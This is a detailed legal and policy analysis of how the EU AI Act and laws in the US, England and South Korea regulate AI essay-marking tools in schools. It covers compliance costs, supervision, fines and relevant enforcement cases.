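The best-known estimates of compliance costs are from 2021. In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. In a supporting study, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

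The figures differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions. The lower one covers a single system and excludes the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. A medical device company would already have such a system, but a small education company probably would not. Neither estimate was made with tools built on another company's language model in mind.

The lower figure looks too small for bias testing alone. Marking 1,260 essays by hand would take 210 hours and cost €8,400 at an assumed €40 an hour, or €16,800 if two examiners mark each essay. The standards also cost money. DIN (2026) sells the draft on risk management from €173.40.

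The higher figures matter most for competition, because smaller vendors have fewer customers to share the cost. A vendor with 200 schools would have to recover between €965 and €1,650 from each for the initial quality management system, and then €357 a year. With 2,000 schools, it would have to recover between €97 and €165 from each, and then €36 a year. The Act's allowances for small companies should reduce these costs, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the reduction for an education vendor.

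## Enforcement so far

Authorities cannot use the AI Act's high-risk rules against a vendor whose essay tool marks unfairly until 2 December 2027. They have questioned model developers under the parts of the Act that already apply, but have apparently fined none, and none of the published questions concern education. Authorities and courts have instead dealt with software in schools under data protection, equality and consumer law. None of their best-known decisions concerns a general-purpose model that marked, placed or admitted students, so these decisions are useful mainly as analogies.

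### Who can act, and since when

| Body | What it can act on | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Unlawful use of pupils' data | May 2018 |
| Equality body | Discrimination by a school, within the limits of national law | Before the AI Act |
| National market surveillance authority | AI systems, their providers and the schools that use them | August 2026; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
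| AI Office | General-purpose models, and some systems built on them | August 2026; high-risk duties from December 2027 |

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the Act. A parent could do so today about a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is AI, but a complaint about an unfair mark belongs with the data protection authority, the equality body or the school's own appeals process. Some parents may also have had nobody to complain to, since the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

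The amended Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or the school where necessary. An equality body investigating low marks for second-language writers could therefore ask for the vendor's test results. However, the law will not require these documents for most essay tools until the high-risk rules apply.

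No authority seems to have announced any action in education under the ban on inferring emotions, although fines for banned practices have been possible since August 2025. Some unannounced work may be under way. Uuk reports that member states exchanged experience on market surveillance and prohibited practices at the 18 November 2026 meeting of the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives.

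The AI Office has been more active on general-purpose models. Its procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how the Commission evaluates a model, appoints outside experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. Three civil society organisations want it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare about themselves. All this concerns severe risks from the most capable models, so a developer could satisfy the Commission on every point even if its model marked pupils unfairly.

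### One model, two supervisors

A developer may sell schools an education assistant built on its own model, while a vendor sells an essay tool built on that model. From December 2027, both products will be high-risk if their providers offer them for marking, but different authorities will supervise the two companies.

The July 2026 amendment gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It makes exceptions for several areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not for education. The AI Office therefore supervises an assistant provided by the model's developer, while a national authority supervises a tool provided by an unrelated vendor. National authorities supervise the schools in both cases, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only if it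 is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

| Product or user | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The model itself | AI Office |
| The developer's own education assistant | AI Office |
| The vendor's essay tool on the same model | National authority |
| A university's own grader on the same model | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large search engine or online platform | AI Office |
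| A school that uses any of these products | National authority |

It is less clear who should supervise the school with the custom "Essay Marker". If the school has become the provider of the marking system, the model and the system no longer have the same provider, which suggests that the national authority is responsible. But Article 75 depends on who "developed" the system, and the model's developer built nearly all of it. The national authority is still the more sensible choice, since the AI Office's power is meant for companies that control both the model and the product.

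The text also does not specify who supervises an assistant that runs on its company's own model for some requests and on a competitor's for others. Switching models could move a marking function from one supervisor to another, even if the function itself did not change.

Central supervision has clear advantages for a product that schools use across the EU, because the AI Office already deals with the developer about its model and one decision is better than 27 conflicting ones. The drawback is that the AI Office is further from the schools. A national authority that hears from ten schools about strange marks cannot investigate the developer itself. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A request sent in March might not get an answer until July, after pupils have received their final grades.

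When a serious incident involves its assistant, the developer reports it to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the pupils are in Slovenia, the Slovene authority may first hear about the incident from the school, which has its own duty to report.

Article 75(2), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* reproduces, adds a rule for general-purpose AI systems that schools can use directly for a high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it. This matters most for assistants that a company has built on someone else's model. The national authority would remain in charge but would not have to test a very complex product alone.

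The AI Office can inspect business premises, order a company to explain its system and make the company's promises legally binding. If the Office's investigation involves a state school's data, the national authority must assist it. The Office must also publish its decisions on binding commitments, breaches and fines, so schools should be able to learn what was wrong with a product they use.

### Fines, and schools that may not face them

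The maximum fines depend on the type of breach. Eduverse lists the main limits:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices;
- €15 million or 3% for most duties of providers and deployers, and for developers' duties concerning their models;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two figures, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. For breaching the high-risk rules, an essay vendor with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000, while a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The AI Office can also charge a company that ignores an order up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For this developer, that would be about €1.4 million a day.

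The amendment extends the lower limit to "small mid-cap" companies, but only for the second and third types of breach. These companies have outgrown the small-company category but, as Orrick explains, have fewer than 750 employees. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million for selling a badly tested essay tool but up to €35 million for a classroom tool that infers emotions.

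State schools may be exempt from these fines, depending on their country's rules for public bodies. The GDPR leaves member states a similar choice, and a Belgian dispute shows that it can matter. Rijo (2026), in *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*, describes a school that sent pupils an online survey about their well-being without telling their parents. A father complained in 2019. The data protection authority fined the private association that runs the school €2,000, then reduced the fine to €1,000 after a court sent the case back.

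Belgium exempts public bodies from such fines, and the association argued that it was one because it provides publicly subsidised education. On 10 September 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, disagreed, saying that Belgian law cannot protect a privately run association from a fine in this way. The opinion does not bind the Court, which does not seem to have ruled yet.

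The AI Act's rule on public bodies uses similar terms, so the Court would probably interpret it similarly. If the Court follows the opinion, a subsidised private school and a nearby state school could use the same essay tool, neglect the same duty and face different penalties. This is hard to justify to pupils, though there is a reasonable argument against fining state schools, since the money comes out of public education. Authorities can still order a state school to change its practices, which usually helps pupils more than a fine.

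### When a new model ends the exemption

Because of the grace period in Article 111, to act against an essay tool from before 2 December 2027, an authority must first show that there have been "significant changes" in the tool's design. For tools meant for public authorities, this requirement ends in August 2030.

Orrick describes the test as whether someone has "substantially modified" the system. Recital 177 supports this reading, but the definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to older products, because an older essay tool has never had a conformity assessment and does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. Only the last part of the definition, a change in the intended purpose, is easy to apply.

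There is a good case for treating every replacement of the model as a significant change, because the model produces the marks and the recital on Article 111 protects further sales only while the design "remains unchanged".

The opposing argument is that the article itself requires a significant change, and a recital cannot override it. A vendor could argue that its design consists of the marking process, the instructions and the teacher's role, and that switching to a newer version of the same model is maintenance. If every new version ended the exemption, it would do little for products that depend on models their developers regularly retire. Nothing in the amendment suggests that legislators wanted to exclude such products.

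The most workable test would be whether the marks change, on average or for any group of pupils, when the vendor reruns the tool on stored essays. No authority has endorsed this test, and the results in the table are only probable.

| Change after 2 December 2027 | Significant? |
|---|---|
| Security fix, same model version | No |
| New version of the model, with almost identical marks | Probably not |
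| New version of the model, with clearly different marks | Probably yes |
| Model from another developer | Probably yes, unless tests show very similar results |
| New function that recommends course levels | Yes |

An authority should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one on sale in December 2027, so that it also notices the combined effect of small updates.

Article 111 does not say who has to make the change that ends the exemption, so a vendor may lose it when the developer alters the model behind the API, even if the vendor has not changed its own product. A change before 2 December 2027 does not count, so a cautious vendor could move to a new model in November 2027 and then try to keep it for years. This is easiest with an open model on the vendor's own machines. The exemption is meant to ease the transition, but it would also give vendors a reason to keep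 marking with an outdated model after fairer ones become available. Vendors that want to rely on it should keep a dated record of every model version, prompt and test result.

### Microsoft and an Austrian school

An Austrian case deals most directly with how a school and a large software company share responsibility. The father of a pupil at a state grammar school asked what data Microsoft 365 Education had collected about her and received incomplete answers. In June 2024 the pupil, helped by the privacy organisation noyb, filed a complaint against the school, the regional education directorate, the education ministry and Microsoft.

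The ministry had negotiated a framework contract with Microsoft, and the school had chosen the product in 2018. Austrian law gives the school and the ministry different data protection duties. In its *Bescheid* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde (Austria's data protection authority) nevertheless held both jointly responsible for the use of the product as a whole, so the pupil could direct her request to either. It dismissed the complaint against the regional directorate, which had played no part in the decision to use the product.

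Microsoft argued that it only processed data on behalf of others. The authority found that the company also used data for its own purposes, such as "business modelling", and was responsible for that use. It concluded that Microsoft, the school and the ministry had all violated the pupil's right of access to her data. The school and the ministry had also failed to inform her properly.

The school and the ministry did not have the information she wanted. At a hearing, ministry officials could not explain which cookies the product used or what "business modelling" meant. The authority had the impression that Microsoft had not disclosed everything during the contract negotiations, but it did not accept lack of access as an excuse. It gave the school and the ministry ten weeks to provide full information, and pointed out that Microsoft had to help them. Microsoft had four weeks to explain its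 purposes in terms a child could understand. The decision imposed no fine, but it required all three to check for unnecessary tracking data and delete any they found.

Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. There seems to be no judgment yet. In January 2026, noyb (2026) reported a second decision, in which the authority found that Microsoft had placed tracking cookies on a pupil's device without consent and gave it four weeks to stop. Microsoft replied that its education product meets all required data protection standards, according to Windows Central's *Austria’s Microsoft ruling signals a new era of liability for cloud platforms*.

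The Austrian decisions concern cookies and access to data, not marks. They come closest to general-purpose models where the authority ordered Microsoft to say whether it had sent the pupil's data to OpenAI, which appeared in her connection records. A school that uses an essay tool could easily face a similar question. If a pupil asks where an essay went after the teacher uploaded it, the school must answer, although the vendor may have sent it to a cloud company and a model developer. Schools should get a list of recipients and purposes from the vendor before they sign a contract.

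The decision also suggests that data protection law can help a school where the AI Act does not. A company that has ruled out the use of its model for marking may not have to help the school meet the Act's high-risk requirements. But if it processes pupils' data on the school's behalf, it must still help the school answer requests about that data. The school would then learn where the essays went, but not whether the marks were accurate.

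Similar disputes have reached US courts. Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four pupils in Spokane, Washington, accuse Microsoft of collecting and profiting from their data through school products. Microsoft has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the pupils had no reasonable expectation of privacy (Law360, *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*). This case, too, concerns data rather than decisions made by AI.

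### Exam monitoring

The best-known European discrimination case about educational software began during the pandemic. Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble logging in to online exams because the monitoring software Proctorio did not recognise her face. She suspected her dark skin was the reason. The university denied it, and she took her complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

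In December 2022, the Institute issued an interim ruling that she had presented enough facts to support a suspicion of discrimination. Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate* reports that the university then had ten weeks to disprove it. Research had shown that facial recognition generally works less well on people with darker skin. DUB's *Proctorio was widely used during Covid* reports that the university relied partly on a non-public investigation commissioned by Proctorio and gave no figures for other students' login times.

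The final ruling, on 17 October 2023, mostly favoured the university. The Ad Valvas article "VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint" reports that the university could show that the problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and the student's glasses. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination first, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information.

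The Institute ruled against the university over its handling of the complaint, which the university had left for seven months. According to Ad Valvas, the Institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) says more mildly that the university had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care", and apologises to the student. The Institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages.

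The interim ruling on Proctorio's face detection matters for essay marking, even though the software is not a general-purpose model. General research and a student's own experience were enough to make the university explain itself, without proof of how the software worked. A pupil who writes in a second language could try the same argument with the published studies of bias in marking, though these are less consistent than the research on facial recognition. A school without its own test results would find that argument hard to answer. The school also could not count on the same leniency in 2028, when there is no emergency and the law requires many schools to assess the risks before they start.

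Data protection authorities and courts have treated exam monitoring inconsistently. In 2021 the Italian authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 for using the monitoring software Respondus. It found, among other things, that the university had not informed students adequately and had no valid legal basis for processing their biometric data. Courts in Amsterdam had accepted the University of Amsterdam's use of Proctorio during the pandemic, rejecting a challenge by its student councils. Both results depended heavily on what data the software collected, what students knew and whether they could have taken the exam in another way, so they conflict less than they seem to. Neither the Italian authority nor the Amsterdam courts tested whether the software was accurate.

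### Detectors and scoring errors in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, alleged in April 2025 that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing found it 53% accurate on general content. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence but does not include a fine.

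The FTC case is a useful but narrow precedent for schools that buy detectors based on a claimed accuracy rate. According to the FTC, the company had developed its detector for academic writing, so the 53% accuracy figure does not show how well it worked on students' essays. The case also concerned the company's claims, so a company that truthfully published a poor accuracy rate would not have broken the same rule, and a school could still use its detector to accuse students.

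Students accused of using AI have had mixed results in court. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to change a pupil's grade while the lawsuit continued. A detector had flagged his history project, but the teacher had also checked how long he had worked on it and found references to books that did not exist. A New York state court later ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student who had denied using AI after a detector flagged his essay. The outcomes suggest that a detector's score is much safer to use as a reason to investigate further than as the main proof. Both disputes involved detectors rather than general-purpose models that judged the quality of the work.

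In 2025, automated scoring by Cognia, Massachusetts's testing contractor, gave wrong marks to about 1,400 essays in the state's school tests. A teacher in Lowell was among those who noticed, when she read her third-graders' essays during the summer and found that some of the scores made no sense. Cognia rescored the essays and the state corrected the results. The error did not lead to a court ruling, and nothing published shows that the scoring system used a general-purpose model.

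From December 2027, an EU authority could ask the provider of such a system why its own checks had missed the errors, if the scores counted towards pupils' grades. The authority would first need to hear about the errors, and in Lowell that depended on a teacher who had the essays, the scores and enough time to compare them.

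## How other countries divide the duties

The AI Act lists marking as a high-risk use, makes the vendor responsible for the tool, and requires so much testing that a vendor practically has to compare groups of pupils. No American, British or Korean law does all three, but some of these laws settle matters the Act leaves open, such as who must warn a school that a tool has changed.

### Colorado's two laws

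Colorado adopted a broad AI law in May 2024 and never applied it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the law regulated developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, including those in education. This made it the closest American counterpart to the AI Act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the law, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April.

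On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that the new law drops mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Those were the parts of the 2024 law most likely to make someone test for bias.

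Davis Polk also writes that the new law will take effect only if the state's attorney general finishes the accompanying rules in time, but the signed text contains no such condition. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page dates the first draft of the rules to 11 August. A revised draft followed on 6 October. The final rules do not seem to have been published yet, with less than four weeks to go.

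#### Which marks count

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision. In education, this means a decision about someone's access to, eligibility for or selection for "an education enrollment or an education opportunity". The law does not define an education opportunity, but it excludes routine academic administration, "classroom personalization" and other low-stakes decisions that do not affect such access.

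The law therefore doesn't cover a weekly quiz, and it probably doesn't cover an ordinary essay mark. It probably does cover a mark that decides whether a pupil may join an advanced course. It is less clear whether it covers marks that matter only later. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of software that sets a scholarship partly by the applicant's high school grade average. If an essay-marking tool had helped to produce that average, it too would have affected the scholarship, but the school that used the tool made no decision about the money. The AI Act avoids this problem because it lists the evaluation itself as high-risk.

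Suppose an essay decides entry to the advanced course, the tool proposes a mark of 14 out of 20, and the teacher gives 14. The October draft presumes that the tool materially influenced the decision, because the teacher reviewed its output and the outcome is consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if the teacher had arrived at 14 independently, and a more accurate tool would trigger it more often.

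A school can rebut the presumption by showing that the teacher independently reviewed substantial information. Marking the essay before seeing the tool's proposed mark would be good evidence of this. Nobody has measured how far proposed marks sway teachers, so it is reasonable to make the school show that its teacher was not swayed.

#### Who answers for the tool

Under Colorado law, the essay tool's vendor is a "developer" and the school is a "deployer". The company that trained the model is also a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the model as a component of such tools. It is not a developer if a vendor built the model into a tool without the company's actual knowledge.

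The vendor must tell the school about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, and how a person should review the output. It must also alert each school directly, "within a reasonable time", to any update likely to change the tool's output materially, including a change to the model's parameters. It may publish the details in release notes. The AI Act has no explicit rule requiring this notice, so European schools have to negotiate for it.

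The vendor has a weaker claim against the model's developer, because the law requires developers to inform deployers, and the vendor is not a deployer. The August draft tries to fill this gap with a rule for "midstream developers", such as a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models. The company must obtain the documentation for those models "to the extent possible" and pass it on to its customers. However, a model developer owes documentation only if someone marketed, sold or configured its model for consequential decisions, so a developer that sells general API access could usually reply that it owes none.

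Colorado's law itself exempts a chat assistant if nobody has advertised, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. The law treats companies that say nothing, or whose advertising contradicts their terms, much as paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft does. But losing the exemption has milder effects in Colorado, because the assistant becomes a covered system only when someone uses it to influence a consequential decision. A school that uses it for letters to parents therefore has no duties under these rules.

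The school with the custom "Essay Marker" is also in an easier position than it would be in the EU. It may have configured an assistant for a new purpose, which can make an organisation a developer. But the law exempts systems that an organisation develops for internal use and does not offer to others, so the school remains a deployer. The drawback is that nobody has to document how well the assistant marks.

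#### What the school owes, and what happens if it discriminates

A deployer must give notice that it uses a covered system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the pupil, the school has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The pupil can then ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, in this case the essay, and must not default to the tool's output. The vendor and the school must keep records for at least three years, whereas the AI Act requires schools to keep logs for six months.

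The law does not require anyone to test for bias. It sets out who pays if a court finds discrimination under the state's existing laws. It divides fault between developers and deployers according to their share in the violation, and a vendor is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for. A contract that makes the school pay for the vendor's discrimination is void, unless the vendor met its information duties and the school used the tool for a purpose the vendor never offered.

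These rules give vendors some reason to test, because a vendor that finds a gap early can correct it before anyone sues. They also give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing, since a pupil could use the results in court. That advice is harder to follow under the AI Act, which requires test reports before the tool goes on sale.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, until 2030 companies and schools get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if it can be corrected, although the full text excludes knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

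### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but they will affect few classrooms. They belong to the state's consumer privacy law, which covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a comparison of the two states' rules, lists three thresholds, and a business has to meet only one:

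- annual revenue of about $28 million;
- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A public school is not such a business. A for-profit college that charges $14,000 a year would reach the revenue threshold with about 2,000 students.

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rules cover decisions that provide or deny "education enrollment or opportunities", among other things. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* gives admission and educational credentials as examples. A single essay mark would therefore be covered only if it determined something like admission or a diploma.

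Human review matters much more in California than in the EU. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the final rules exclude decisions with "human involvement". To qualify, the reviewer must understand the output, weigh it with other information and have the authority to change the decision. A college could therefore fall under the rules if its lecturers accept the AI's marks in bulk, but would not if they read every final paper and can change its mark.

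Unlike the European Commission's approach to classification, this rewards colleges for reading their students' work. But each college decides whether its own review is good enough, and even careful review can miss a small, consistent bias.

A covered college must tell students about the tool in advance, give them information about its decision on request, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. There is an exception for tools used solely to assess applicants' ability, if they work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A college that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its tool meets the condition, and testing is the obvious way to get it, but a college that offers appeals instead doesn't need that evidence.

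### Federal law in the United States

No US federal statute deals specifically with AI that marks students' work, so older laws apply. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes public schools and nearly all universities. The school is responsible for the marks even when another company's tool produced them.

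The main difficulty is proving intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, not over practices that have unequal effects. If a tool marks down non-native phrasing without anyone intending it to, the problem is mostly one of effects. Federal agencies have had more freedom to act on such cases, but an executive order of April 2025 directed them to give such enforcement low priority. A pupil with dyslexia may have a better claim, because disability law can require a school to adapt its assessments.

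The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 protects student records. A school may give essays to a vendor without parents' consent if, among other conditions, it keeps direct control over how the vendor uses them. Parents, and students once they are 18 or at college, can inspect records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. They can use the law to challenge a mark that someone recorded wrongly, but not to argue that the essay deserved a better one.

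This limit creates a problem in Colorado, where schools subject to FERPA may use their existing procedures to provide corrections and human review. One sentence of the state law allows this only if the school also offers reconsideration "where applicable". Under the next, a school that has set up a process to comply with FERPA does not need a separate one. A school could read the second sentence as permission to offer only its FERPA procedure, which would not reopen the judgement behind the mark. The first sentence suggests that legislators wanted more, and the final rules could make this clear.

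The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counts these efforts among the developments that led Colorado to rewrite its law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

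No such override seems to have affected either state's rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new Colorado law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan expected both states' rules to start on time. Schools in both states should prepare for January, although Colorado's attorney general has said enforcement will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

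### England's product standards and exam rules

England's Department for Education directly addresses companies that sell AI to schools, through standards rather than a statute. Its *Generative AI* (2026) standards, updated on 19 January, list automated marking among the educational uses that a supplier should declare. The standards therefore cover the essay tool without anyone having to decide whether it is high-risk.

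The standards have no penalties of their own, though they refer to laws that do. They say schools "may also find these standards helpful", but the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), training material for staff, says to "always follow" them. A vendor that ignores the standards is more likely to lose customers than to be fined.

The vendor that supplies the school must make sure the standards are met, even those that only the model's developer can meet. This gives the school one company to ask. However, the vendor has no right to information from the developer, so it must rely on its contract or on its own tests.

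The department expects suppliers to test their products with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users and use cases", and to test new models before release. The users of a marking tool are teachers, so a supplier could test its product with 50 different teachers and never check how it marks pupils who speak Polish at home. The department links this standard to equality law, so it presumably wants suppliers to look for discrimination, but it does not ask them to compare marks between groups.

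Another standard could make such comparisons harder. It bars suppliers from using pupils' work for commercial purposes, including product development, without permission from the copyright owner, or from a parent if the pupil is under 18. This protects pupils, but a vendor that wants 1,260 real essays for a bias test may need 1,260 permissions. The department could exempt tests whose only purpose is to check for unfairness. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, it is already preparing practical examples of the standards with Oxford's education department. An example about marking could address both problems.

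State schools have a stronger duty under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. A pupil could use the same argument against a school that bought an essay tool without asking about bias. But a court might expect less of a school than of a police force that scans crowds, and the duty to have "due regard" does not require any particular test.

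England has a separate regulator for exams, Ofqual, which oversees qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual said in 2024 that an exam board using AI as the sole marker would break its rules, which require human judgement. AI may still help, for example by checking examiners' consistency. The exam board is responsible for the result and risks a fine. Ofqual's requirement is stricter than the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee a marking system but does not require a person to mark each script. Ofqual's requirement does not apply to marks that a teacher gives during the year, unless they count towards a regulated qualification.

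### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before any of the EU's high-risk rules. Its list of "high-impact" areas includes the evaluation of students in early childhood, primary and secondary education. The essay tool falls within this area if a secondary school uses it and it can significantly affect pupils' basic rights, but not if a university uses it.

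The duties fall on businesses that develop AI or build products and services with it, so the vendor is responsible for the essay tool. It must manage risks, arrange human supervision, keep documents, and have a plan for explaining the tool's results and the main criteria behind them. The school is probably only a "user", with no comparable duties. Under the Act, pupils are "affected persons", who should be able to get a meaningful explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

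A business can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact. A similar option would help companies that offer chat assistants in Europe, which have to classify their own products under guidelines that are still in draft.

The Act calls on businesses to try to assess the effects on basic rights, but does not require the vendor to compare groups of pupils. It directs public bodies to give preference to products that have been assessed in this way. That preference may influence vendors more than the threat of a fine, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

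When a school configures its own marking assistant, there may be no one with a duty to test it. A school that is only a user has no such duty, and the company that supplied the assistant may never have offered it for marking.

### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has been working on a legal instrument for AI in education since 2023. This work has not yet produced any binding rules for schools or vendors. The Council's general convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, places duties on the states that ratify it and does not list educational uses.

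A specific instrument would be most useful if it covered what product law does not, such as pupils' right to refuse AI marking or to have a say before their school adopts it. It could also apply in countries outside the EU, where pupils may have no right to an explanation like the one in the AI Act.

### Comparison with the EU

| System | Does it cover the essay tool? | Who answers? | Must anyone test for bias? | Applies from |
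|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if marks count | Vendor; school for its use | In effect, yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado | If a mark decides an opportunity | Vendor and school | No | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Rarely | Large for-profit school | No, but one exception makes it useful | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal law | Yes, through general laws | School | No | Already applies |
| England | Yes | Vendor; state school under equality law; exam board for exams | State schools must look into bias | Already applies; product standards not binding |
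| South Korea | Yes, below university level | Vendor | No; assessment encouraged | 22 January 2026 |

The main advantage of Colorado's approach over the EU's is that it can cover a general-purpose assistant whose purpose wasn't fixed in advance. If a school starts using one for placement in March, the school's duties start then, whatever the company wrote in its manual. The weakness is that nobody has to check the assistant beforehand. A pupil who gets a bad result learns from the notice that software played a part, but not that the same essay would have scored higher in more native-sounding English.

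Schools that adapt an assistant themselves are worst off under the AI Act, which may give them a provider's duties without the information they need to fulfil them. Colorado and South Korea spare schools these duties but leave the assistant's marks untested. England's equality duty suits state schools better because it requires them to make inquiries in proportion to what is at stake, rather than certify a product. It would work better still if schools could require the model's developer to answer their questions.

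On paper, the AI Act gives vendors more help from model developers than any of the other systems, because it requires both model documentation and a written agreement. Colorado's law is stronger on notice of updates. The European Commission could correct this weakness in the AI Act without new legislation by including a notice period in its voluntary contract terms.

England can also change its rules much faster than the EU. The department added standards on pupils' cognitive and emotional development a year after the first edition, while the EU needed an amending regulation even to change a date. The drawback of this flexibility is that vendors can ignore England's standards.

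It makes sense for a vendor that sells in several of these places to run the EU's tests in all of them. It could use the same figures for each group of pupils to defend itself against a discrimination claim in Colorado and to answer questions from a head teacher in England who has read *Bridges*.
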